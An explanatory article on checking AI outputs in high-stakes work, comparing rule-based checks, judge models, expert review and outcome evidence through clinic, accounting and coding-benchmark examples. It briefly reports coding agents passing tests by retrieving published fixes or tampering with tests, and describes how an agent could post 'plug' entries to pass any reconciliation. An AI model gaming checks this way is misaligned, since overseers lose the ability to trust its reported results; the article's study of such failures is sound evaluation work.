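# Verifying AI outputs in high-stakes use: rule-based checks, judge models, expert review and later outcomes

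## Three ways to recognise a good output, and what a pass tells you

Verifying an AI output means deciding whether something a model has produced, such as a letter, a program or a diagnosis, is good enough to act on. Software engineers have tested programs for decades, and medicine, accounting and law have their own ways of checking human work. Language models make the problem more pressing because they produce drafts cheaply and in bulk, and a bad draft often looks much like a good one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the human capacity to validate and audit has replaced intelligence as the binding constraint on economic growth. Whether or not that holds for whole economies, a hospital or bank that wants to hand work to a model faces a similar limit, because it can safely hand over only as much as it can check.

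A *requirement* is one condition that an output must meet to count as good. A *check* is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output against a requirement. Most outputs have many requirements, which have to be checked in different ways. Some can be settled by a *rule-based check*, which a fixed program carries out without interpretation. A *judge model* can help with requirements that need interpretation. It is a language model that decides whether another model's output meets a requirement, usually using a *rubric*, which is a written list of requirements, often with points attached. The remaining requirements need *expert review*, which is assessment by a person qualified in the field, or *outcome evidence*, which consists of facts that appear after someone has used the output and show whether it was right.

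### An example: one request to an insurer

In an invented case, a rheumatology clinic uses an AI agent to prepare requests for an insurer to approve treatment. One patient has rheumatoid arthritis, and her doctor wants to put her on an expensive injected drug. The agent fills in a form with a diagnosis code, a drug code, the number of doses, the price per dose and the total, and drafts a letter explaining why she needs the drug.

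A program can look up the codes in the official list and redo the multiplication in milliseconds, with the same result every time. But these checks would miss a false statement in the letter. Suppose the letter states that the patient took methotrexate, the usual first drug, for three months without relief, while her chart records that she stopped after five weeks because of nausea. Every code on the form is valid and the total is right, but the statement that matters most to the insurer is false. To catch the error, a judge model or a human reader has to find the note in the chart and compare it with the letter.

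Another question is whether the drug was right for her. A rheumatologist can give an opinion today, but part of the answer depends on the state of her joints months later. The insurer's decision comes sooner, but it is evidence about a different requirement, since an insurer can approve a poor treatment or refuse a good one.

### Cost, delay, coverage and error

| Kind of check | Cost per output | Delay | What it can cover | Typical error |
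|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Almost nothing, once someone has written the rule | Usually milliseconds to minutes | Only what someone managed to state as a rule | Accepts any fault the rule does not mention |
| Judge model with a rubric | One or more model calls | Seconds to minutes | Much of what a text or a record can settle | Accepts fluent, coherent mistakes |
| Expert review | Skilled working time | Hours to weeks | Questions of professional judgement | Experts miss things and disagree with each other |
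| Later outcome | Often little to record, but the harm may already have happened | Days to years | Whether the output worked in use | Other causes also affect the outcome |

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team, makes a similar comparison for coding agents. It compares checks on scalability (whether they can produce verdicts cheaply in bulk), faithfulness (how much of the user's real intent the verdicts reflect) and robustness (whether the verdicts hold up on unusual inputs and against a model being trained to satisfy them). By its account, unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture little of the user's intent. Judge models are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but does not scale. No check yet has all three properties, according to the paper.

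"Fairly robust" needs some qualification even for tests. The same team saw its agents pass tests by retrieving the published fix or tampering with the tests. On three variants of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real code repositories, the rate of tasks "resolved" through such shortcuts was 28.57%. It fell to 0.56% once the team added a judge of task quality and monitored the agents' behaviour.

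### The share of bad outputs among those that pass

A check's *false pass rate* is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that it rejects. The clinic most wants to know how many of the letters that passed are bad, which neither rate measures.

To get that number one also needs to know how many letters were bad to begin with. Write *b* for the share of bad outputs before the check, *f* for the false pass rate and *a* for the false alarm rate. A share *b* × *f* of all outputs is bad and gets through. A share (1 − *b*) × (1 − *a*) is good and gets through. So:

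bad share among accepted outputs = *b* × *f* / (*b* × *f* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *a*))

Suppose 10% of the agent's letters contain a claim that the chart does not support, and the clinic's judge model has a false pass rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 letters:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good letters | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad letters | 20 | 80 | 100 |
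| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 accepted letters, 20 are bad, or about 2.3%. This is tolerable despite the judge's 20% false pass rate because most letters were good before anyone checked them. If 30% of the letters had been bad, the same judge would have left 8.3% bad among its passes. Doubling the false alarm rate to 10% would raise the original 2.3% only to 2.4%, while doubling the false pass rate to 40% would raise it to 4.5%. False alarms also cost money, because somebody has to read the 125 rejected letters to find the 45 that are fine.

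A check's false pass rate depends on what counts as "bad". Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are bad, of which 30 have a wrong code or total and the other 70 have only an unsupported claim in the letter. A flawless rule-based check of codes and totals has a false pass rate of zero against its own requirements, but 70% against the request as a whole. Of the 970 requests it accepts, 70 (about 7%) are bad. Both false pass rates are correct, but it is easy to quote the first when the second matters.

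People often summarise a check by how frequently it agrees with an expert. If the good and bad labels in the table come from an expert, the judge model agrees with that expert on 935 letters out of 1,000, or 93.5%. But a program that accepted every letter without reading it would agree on 900. *Kappa* is a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for this. With *p* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement that chance would give:

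kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The judge accepts 87.5% of letters and the expert 90%. If they decided independently, they would both accept 0.875 × 0.9 = 78.75% of letters and both reject 0.125 × 0.1 = 1.25%, so they would agree on 80% by chance. They actually agree on 93.5%, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the program that accepts everything gets.

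Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad outputs as well as on the judge's error rates. If only 1% of letters were bad and the same judge's error rates were unchanged, kappa would drop to about 0.22. This makes kappas from different streams of work hard to compare. Kappa also treats a false pass and a false alarm as equally serious, which they rarely are.

The error rates in the formula are less stable than they look, because they depend on which model produced the output. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged the solutions of all the others without seeing the answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false pass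 rate rose from 32% to 83%. This is probably because weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones build a coherent argument on an early mistake.

Here is an example that puts those two rates into the formula with some invented numbers. A clinic has an agent whose letters are bad 40% of the time, and a judge with a false pass rate of 32% and a false alarm rate of 5%. About 18% of accepted letters are bad, less than half the agent's own rate. The clinic then upgrades to an agent whose letters are bad only 10% of the time, and the judge's false pass rate rises to 83%. Now about 9% of accepted letters are bad. That is an improvement, but it is only slightly below the new agent's own rate, so the check is contributing very little. The models in this experiment are old and mostly small by 2026 standards, so the percentages probably don't transfer. The rise in false passes as agents improve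 seems more reliable, since Zhou and colleagues found it in all three subjects and again with reasoning models, so a false pass rate measured on last year's agent is weak evidence about this year's.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for judge models rests on the idea that checking an output takes less ability, or less work, than producing it. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the extreme example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where finding the factors is practically impossible but confirming them takes a split second. When checking is that much easier, an unreliable producer is acceptable because users can discard the failures.

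*The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that people use one term for several different gaps. The factual gap is between recalling a name and picking it from a list. The computational gap is the one in the factoring example. In the aesthetic gap, a model prefers a stronger model's writing to its own but can't match it, and nobody has an objective measure of who is right.

The best-known statement of the optimistic view comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) he proposes that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties of such a task:

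1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: one can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: one can easily rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei notes that checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but testing it would take years. He also notes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases save a reader from going through the code line by line.

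He offers the history of AI benchmarks as evidence for the law. Most were easy to verify, and AI has since solved most of them. This gives the law some support, but he acknowledges that people choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to score, so the record is little evidence about tasks that are hard to verify. The law is also about training, and only indirectly about checking a system in use. If the law is roughly right, models in the clinic will improve fastest on codes and totals, which were already easy to check, and more slowly on whether the drug suits the patient, where mistakes are hardest to notice.

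*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that models needed in web research to find an answer and to check a proposed one. Checking took fewer calls on most tasks, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. The paper also mentions a case where checking is harder, since code may be fairly simple to write but can need a full audit to make sure it has no security holes.

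That case is close to the main point of an objection that AI safety researchers have debated at length. The intuition that checking is easier than producing comes largely from problems like factoring, which belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The claim then amounts to "where checking is easy, checking is easier than producing". Outside that class, checking can be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

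Defenders reply that delegation doesn't require judging every possible case. A client who can't tell whether a program will stop can ask for one that obviously will, or for a proof. Ordinary work seems to support this, since reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one. Critics answer that reviewing takes less effort only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that sending work back helps only when the client has noticed a reason for doubt. A producer under pressure to pass will tend towards work whose faults don't show. Defenders respond that a second system can look for faults, and that a specific fault is usually quick to confirm once somebody points it out.

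The last reply seems right as far as it goes, but confirming a fault is different from confirming that there are none. In the insurance case, one page of the chart is enough to confirm that it records three months of methotrexate, but confirming that the letter leaves out nothing that would change the decision requires reading the whole chart. Much of the dispute seems to arise because one side is thinking of the first kind of requirement and the other of the second. Even if checking is easier than the original work, a check that takes a tenth of the effort can still be too laborious, or miss too much, to rely on.

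A judge model also may not exploit the asymmetry where it exists. Zhou and colleagues found that their judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, in 39.1% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct solution, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

### When nobody can say what the right output is

So far there has always been a right answer to compare with. Software testers use the term *test oracle* for whatever determines whether a program's output is correct, and *oracle problem* for the difficulty of obtaining one. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote that some programs have no oracle, and that for others, working out the correct output by other means is too hard in practice. This is common, since people often write a program to find an answer they don't have.

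*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function should return "false" for 1900, but a tester can tell only if she already knows the calendar rule about centuries from a source other than the program. Without such knowledge, testers use partial substitutes. They can check a condition that any correct output must meet, such as that every leap year is divisible by 4, compare two related runs that should agree, or run two separate programs for the same job and investigate every disagreement.

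A language model can now write the oracle or act as one, and Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which it does. In just over half, the verdict isn't based on a specification, meaning a written description of what the program should do. Their most useful observation is that "LLM as a judge" describes how someone reached a verdict but not why anyone should trust it. They suggest asking what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict. In the clinic, a judge model with access to the patient's chart and one relying on general medical knowledge may both return "supported", but only the first verdict can be traced to a page in the chart. Mughal and Bilal acknowledge that their ranking of the sources behind a verdict is conceptual, and they did not measure error rates for each source.

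A check that relies on a bad source of authority can appear to work and still be worthless. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that tests written by language models tend to check for what the code currently does instead of what its designers intended. If the code is wrong, such a test passes and records the error as expected behaviour. The clinic would make the same mistake if it gave its judge model the letter without the chart.

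Disagreement between people also limits how accurate a check can be. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks where the input alone determines the right output, tasks that also require further context, and tasks where the right output still depends on who is evaluating. The paper proves that no deterministic check can be perfectly accurate for the last group. The methotrexate claim needs only the chart as further context. Whether the drug was the right choice may depend on the evaluator, because two competent rheumatologists can disagree about the same patient. If they agree with each other at a kappa of 0.6 and a judge model reaches 0.6 against one of them, the clinic has little reason to rate the model below a colleague, but that score is also weak evidence that the model is right.

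## Schemas, lookups and reconciliation

Rule-based checks vary widely in how much they prove. The weakest test only the format of an output, while the strongest compare it with a record that someone else made. On the clinic's form, a weak check confirms that the box for the number of doses contains a whole number, and a strong one confirms that the number matches the doctor's prescription.

### Checking the form

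A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the form an output must take. It lists the fields, marks which are required and gives each a type, such as text, date or whole number. Most schemas for language models describe JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields. If an output passes the schema check, the next program can read it, but the values may still be wrong.

Developers can check the form afterwards and ask the model to try again if it fails, or they can prevent most failures with *constrained decoding*. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. With constrained decoding, the provider first compiles the schema into a grammar, which keeps track of how far the output has got and which tokens may come next. Before each pick, the program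 sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for an allowed token *t*, the new probability is:

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (sum of *p* over all allowed tokens)

Suppose the model is filling in the "doses" field, where the schema requires a whole number and the right answer is 6. The model gives a 50% probability to a quotation mark, which would begin the word "six", 30% to the digit 6 and 20% to the digit 9. The grammar rules out the quotation mark, so 6 rises to 60% and 9 to 40%. The output is now certain to be a number, but the odds between 6 and 9 are still three to two, because the grammar contains no information about the patient. The chance of a wrong number has doubled, and a wrong number is harder to notice than a word in a number field.

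A related problem is that required fields can force the model to invent values. If the schema requires a start date for methotrexate and the chart doesn't give one, every output the grammar allows contains an invented date. If the schema allows an explicit "no value", the model can at least record that the date is missing.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models that follow a schema also return correct values. It gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, and compared every value with a reference answer. The sources were Wikipedia passages, document images and recorded meetings, all converted to text before the models received them, so poor image or speech recognition can't explain the errors. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of the values right for text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. Valid JSON was far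 more common than correct values. GPT-5.4 followed the schema on 99.97% of the text records but got the whole answer right on only about 49%. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35", which no schema would reject.

Harsh scoring accounts for part of the gap. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference answer is "American", a correct list in a different order loses its points, and an output that breaks the schema scores zero on every value. With partial credit for overlapping words, the best score on the meetings rises from 24% to 46%, which is still poor given that the transcripts contain the answers. The company behind the benchmark also included its own model in the test, though it didn't come first on any of the three.

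Singh and colleagues also tried enforcing the schema for three models on the meetings. The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. The share of valid outputs rose by about ten points for two of the models but fell by six for GPT-5.4, even though enforcement is supposed to guarantee valid output. One possible cause is the limit on output length, since an answer that is cut off is invalid even if the grammar allowed every token in it.

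*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from late 2025 could extract data from 35 PDF documents, including loan agreements, résumés and company filings. With the schema given only in the prompt, 51% of the 210 outputs passed the schema check, but only 72.9% of the fields in those outputs were correct. Some of the failures resembled false alarms, since 31 of the 103 came from a stray comma, which a strict parser rejects even if the values are correct. No model produced a valid output for any company filing, where the schema had 369 fields.

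Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the providers' structured-output modes, which use constrained decoding. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, and the best model's share of correct fields, counting invalid outputs as zero, fell from 6.9% to 5.5%. They suggest two reasons. First, a large schema compiles into a large grammar, which may exceed a provider's limits or leave the model with less capacity for the document. Second, a model that has trouble while writing free text can skip a field or leave out a section, but under constrained decoding it has to follow the full structure until it runs out of tokens.

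Much of the fall, though, occurred because structured-output modes support only part of the schema language, and every provider rejected the résumé schema. Résumés had supplied 26 of the 107 valid outputs and 240 of the 844 correct fields in the first run. Without them, there were 604 correct fields in the first run and 608 in the second. Individual models still changed in both directions, with GPT-5.2 rising from 6% to 51% on research papers and GPT-5 falling from 87% to 70% on loan agreements. The experiment is therefore good evidence that providers may reject a complicated schema, but much weaker evidence that enforcing one makes a model less accurate.

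### Permitted values

A schema can also restrict a field to certain values, such as the codes for drugs that an insurer covers. This catches invented values, but a wrong value still passes if it is on the list.

How much this leaves unchecked depends partly on the length of the list. In accounting, the list is the *chart of accounts*, which contains every category to which a company can assign money. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) gave 12 recent models 118 real crypto-asset transactions from seven organisations, each with the organisation's chart, and compared the models' entries with the organisations' entries. The median chart had 569 accounts. In each model's best of three attempts, the amounts were right 97.8% of the time on average, but the most important account was right only 56.3% of the time. The typical error was to choose a generic account where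 the organisation used a specific one. Some of these "errors" may be defensible choices, because nobody independently audited the organisations' entries for the benchmark.

Restricting the list of allowed categories still helps. The accounting-software company Digits reported fewer wrongly coded transactions after it blocked categories outside the client's chart of accounts, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Digits was describing its own product, but the result is plausible because the rule removes a whole class of mistakes with almost no effort.

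### Consistency between fields

The next check compares parts of the output with each other. On the clinic's form, the number of doses times the price per dose must equal the total. Passing this check shows that the numbers agree, but the check misses an error carried consistently through all of them.

*Double-entry bookkeeping* is built around this kind of check. Accountants record every transaction as a *debit* to one account and an equal *credit* to another, or sometimes to several. Debits increase what a business owns and its expenses, while credits increase its debts, its income and the owners' stake. Paying the rent, for example, is a debit to rent and a credit to cash. Total debits must therefore equal total credits, and what the business owns must equal what it owes plus the owners' stake. If either equation fails, somebody has made a mistake.

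The converse doesn't hold. Here is an invented month in the clinic's books, in which an AI agent has made the last two entries wrongly:

| What happened | Debit | Credit | Amount posted | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients paid 8,000 in fees | Cash | Fee income | 8,000 | Nothing |
| The clinic bought an ultrasound machine for 3,000 | Office supplies | Cash | 3,000 | The debit belongs in equipment |
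| The clinic paid 1,200 in rent | Rent | Cash | 2,100 | Two digits are swapped |

Debits and credits both total 13,100, so the ledger balances. But it shows a profit of 2,900, when the true profit is 6,800 before depreciation on the machine.

When bookkeepers wrote the two sides by hand, an error often affected only one of them, so the totals didn't match. A program that copies one number to both sides can't make that kind of error, so a balanced ledger is weaker evidence that its work is correct. To test their scoring, Khattab and colleagues replaced every amount in correct entries with 999.99. The entries still balanced and passed every required check except the one that compared them with the recorded answer. The models' entries generally balanced too, even though many used the wrong account. A balance check on those entries would have had a false pass rate close to 100%.

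### Looking things up in a register

A stronger check compares the output with a *register*, a list that someone else maintains, such as a medical board's list of licensed doctors or a database of court decisions. Looking up a doctor's licence number shows whether the licence exists and usually whether it is still valid. Comparing other details as well makes the check much stronger. A policy number alone might belong to another patient, but if the name and date of birth also match, it almost certainly belongs to the right person.

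Lookups don't catch a real item used in the wrong place. For example, M06.9 (unspecified rheumatoid arthritis) and M10.9 (unspecified gout) are both real diagnosis codes, so a lookup accepts either one for any patient. Similarly, finding a court decision in a database proves that a lawyer's citation isn't invented, but the decision may not support the lawyer's argument. A lookup against an out-of-date register can also reject a doctor who qualified last week.

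A lookup also can't detect omissions, because it checks only the items in the output. If the agent leaves a second diagnosis off the form, the lookup won't flag it.

### Reconciliation

*Reconciliation* means comparing two records of the same facts and explaining every difference. Checking each record against the other can expose a missing item as well as a false one.

Assuming the clinic started the month with no cash, its ledger shows 2,900 left in the bank, but the bank's statement shows 3,800. An experienced bookkeeper would notice that the difference of 900 is divisible by nine, which often means that someone has swapped two digits. Checking the payments one by one traces the difference to the rent.

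A reconciliation can test only the facts that both records contain. Suppose a clinic buys an ultrasound machine for 3,000 and records it in the wrong account. The ledger and the bank statement match because both show 3,000 going out, but the bank has no record of how the clinic should classify the purchase. Only someone who checks the invoice or has seen the machine could settle that.

Comparing only the closing balances can also miss errors that cancel out. If the agent had recorded the fees as 8,900 as well, the ledger would show a closing balance of 3,800, the same as the bank's, and only a line-by-line comparison would reveal the two errors. Some differences aren't errors. For example, a payment recorded in the ledger on the last day of the month may reach the bank two days later. A program can match the lines and list the differences, but explaining them often takes judgement.

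Current models are unreliable at reconciliation. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks written by accountants and set in ten invented companies. On the 61 reconciliation tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the marking criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the 160 tasks fully right in all eight attempts.

### Building the books from documents

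*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates the arithmetic from the rest of the job more clearly. It uses a program that follows human-written accounting rules to generate bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and irrelevant papers for fictional businesses. The main test set has 710 bundles. In 480, the documents agree, and the model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the final balance sheet. The other 230 contain a deliberate contradiction, such as an expired tax exemption that the business still applied, and the model should name the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

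Each of the six models got two scores on the 480 consistent bundles. The first was for the balance sheet the model reported. For the second, a program instead calculated the balance sheet by applying the model's own entries to the opening balances.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet correct when replayed from the entries | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 41 |
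| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26 |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 0 |

Four models often wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet but then failed to add them up. GPT-5's totals were consistent with its entries, but it was still wrong more than half the time. Grok-4.3 had a small gap between its entries and totals partly because it submitted only 40% of the expected number of entries, so its totals matched an incomplete record. Checking that totals agree with entries can therefore miss omitted entries.

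The citations were less accurate than the numbers. On a smaller set of 143 bundles, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the right accounts and amount. Stronger instructions about citing reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points, but removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4, so the model's main difficulty seems to be picking the right document from among irrelevant ones. A balance check can't detect wrong citations, which become a problem when a reviewer looks up the cited invoice to confirm an amount and finds a different transaction.

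The same model rarely chose the wrong account in *FinBalance*, making 85 such errors compared with 3,890 entries with faulty citations. In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, choosing the wrong account was among the most common errors. The difference is probably because Tumpati and colleagues' generator for *FinBalance* follows one fixed set of accounting policies, while real organisations have hundreds of accounts and their own habits. If so, the synthetic benchmark understates how often this kind of error occurs in practice.

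Tumpati and colleagues also used the program to give models feedback. When a model's reported balance sheet disagreed with its entries, the program returned the difference for each section, for example that current assets were 48,500 in the report and 51,300 according to the entries. The model could then revise once, which raised the share of correct reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for three of the models with large gaps.

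The same feedback made the models worse at spotting contradictions. The share of contradictions they named correctly fell by 17 percentage points for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash lost 13 points, which could be chance. A second round of feedback increased its loss to 21.7 points, which probably isn't chance, and added only about three points to its gain on balance sheets. The paper's explanation is that a list of differences pushes the model to make the numbers agree instead of checking whether the documents can agree at all.

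Most of the benefit is available without that drawback. Tumpati and colleagues looked at 45 bundles where Gemini 3 Flash's entries led to the right balance sheet but the one it reported was wrong. One round of feedback repaired 84.4% of them. Replacing the model's totals with the program's would, by definition, have repaired all of them without asking the model to make its figures agree.

Accounting errors also build up over time. The AI research group Penrose tested this with *AccountingBench*, a benchmark in which models close a real software company's books month by month for a year. Public Accountant reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars, later in the year. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had interpreted the source data correctly,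 and then had difficulty fixing the entries. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones would probably stay accurate for longer. But each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so any error that the monthly checks miss carries forward.

### Who wrote the second record?

The ledger feedback in *FinBalance* compared two things the same model had written. It could reveal contradictions between them but not a misread invoice, because the misreading would appear in both. The bank statement exposed the wrong rent figure because the bank had counted the money independently of the clinic's ledger.

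The second record has to be independent of the system being checked, meaning an error in one should not make the same error likely in the other. Suppose an agent enters 100 wrong amounts. If the second record repeats three of those errors, the comparison misses three, for a false pass rate of 3%. If the second record is a report the agent generated from its own ledger, it repeats all 100 errors and the comparison misses them all.

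A record used to check an agent's work can easily lose its independence without anyone noticing. Suppose the clinic lets its agent pay the bills as well as record them. The agent misreads the rent as 2,100, pays that amount and posts it to the ledger. The bank statement then shows 2,100 as well. It is still a reliable record of what the clinic paid, but it is no longer independent evidence of what the clinic owed. To check the amount owed, someone would have to compare the payment with the lease or the landlord's own account. A faulty source document causes the same problem. If a supplier's invoice contains the wrong price, the ledger and the payment will both repeat the error, and only a comparison with the original order will reveal it.

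The agent may also be able to change the second record or choose which parts of it are checked. Bookkeepers call an entry a *plug* if it is posted only to make a difference disappear. An agent told to close the books and allowed to post adjustments can use plugs to pass any reconciliation. Reconciliation is safer if the checking program fetches the bank's data itself, from a source the agent can't write to, and a person reviews every adjustment that has no supporting document.

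Part of the claim about methotrexate in the clinic's letter can be reconciled with the pharmacy's record, even though the claim seemed to need a reader. The pharmacy records what it dispensed and when, and neither the agent nor the clinic writes that record. If the pharmacy dispensed only five weeks' supply, the claim of three months is in serious doubt. If it dispensed three months' supply, the records agree, but the patient may still have stopped taking the tablets after five weeks.

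## Software tests and formal proofs

Reconciliation needs a second record of the same facts, and a new program usually has none. Programmers instead write down what the program should do in particular cases, run it on those cases and compare the results. Each comparison is a *test*, and a collection of tests is a *test suite*. A program passes the suite only if it passes every test. Mathematicians and some programmers use a stricter method, *formal proof*, in which a computer checks an argument that covers every case.

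### How a wrong program passes and a right one fails

Suppose the clinic's injected drug comes in packs of four pens, one pen per dose, and the clinic asks an AI agent for a function that works out how many packs to order. The agent writes this in Python, where `//` means division with the remainder dropped:

```python
def packs_needed(doses):
    return doses // 4 + 1
```

The clinic's suite has three tests. One dose should need one pack, six should need two and ten should need three. The function passes all three tests. But nobody thought to test a full pack of four doses, for which the function returns two packs instead of one. It makes the same mistake for every multiple of four.

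A test establishes what a program does with one input, so a suite is a sample of the program's behaviour. If a program is wrong on a share *q* of its possible inputs, and *n* tests pick their inputs at random, then:

chance that the wrong program passes = (1 − *q*)^*n*

The pack function is wrong on a quarter of its inputs, so three random tests would miss the error 42% of the time. If an error affected only one input in 1,000, 100 random tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 tests to bring that below 5%. Good testers do better because they choose inputs where mistakes are likely, such as zero or an exactly full pack, but they have to think of the possible mistake first.

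A test suite can also reject a correct program. The right formula here is `(doses + 3) // 4`. Suppose the programmer who wrote the tests had solved the problem with a helper function called `round_up`, and one of her tests calls that function by name. An agent that submits only the formula gets the right answer for every number of doses, but it fails that test because `round_up` doesn't exist. Nobody told the agent to define that function, and the clinic doesn't need it.

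### Errors in the tests for coding agents

SWE-bench, the set of programming tasks on which the Qwen Team saw its agents take shortcuts, has both problems. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request that a project's developers have already dealt with. The agent receives the report or request and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the patch. Others already pass and should keep passing, to check that the patch hasn't broken the features they cover.

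In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen after three engineers had reviewed each candidate task to screen out unfair tests. Many unfair tests still got through. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test suite, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks was based on a change that fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three although the description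 mentioned only one.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the overall rate would be about 16%. The 59.4% figure is the share of these tasks that are flawed, not a false alarm rate, because a flawed test suite may still accept some correct patches.

A model can pass an unfair test because the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model correctly connected the parameter with a later version of the software. The tasks come from public code, which AI companies also use for training. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description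 for some tasks, so passing those tasks may reflect memory more than skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents classed 200 tasks as broken, with a researcher making the final decision, and software engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

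Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions because the tests are too strict or the description omits something the tests check. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents chose it in only 4.1%. Low coverage is probably easier to overlook, because a false pass looks like a success, while the rejection of a patch that looks right gives someone a reason to investigate. OpenAI's first audit was especially unlikely to find false passes, since it covered only tasks that a model had often failed.

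### What maintainers made of the patches that passed

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, examined patches that had passed the tests. It recruited four *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, produced by five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would *merge* each patch, meaning add it to the project's main code, and gave a reason if they refused. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each one.

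The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions are a noisy standard. METR adjusted for this by dividing every merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points higher under the tests than under maintainer review, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

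Many of the refusals were for poor quality, such as code that was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed every test. Only these more serious refusals show that the tests accepted code that doesn't work. The tests never checked style, although a project that has to maintain the code for years has good reason to care about it. The distinction also matters when comparing models. Claude Opus 4 had barely more merges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality.

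The study may understate what agents can do in practice. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025. METR claims only that the test scores overstated how many acceptable patches the agents had written, not that the agents were incapable of writing them.

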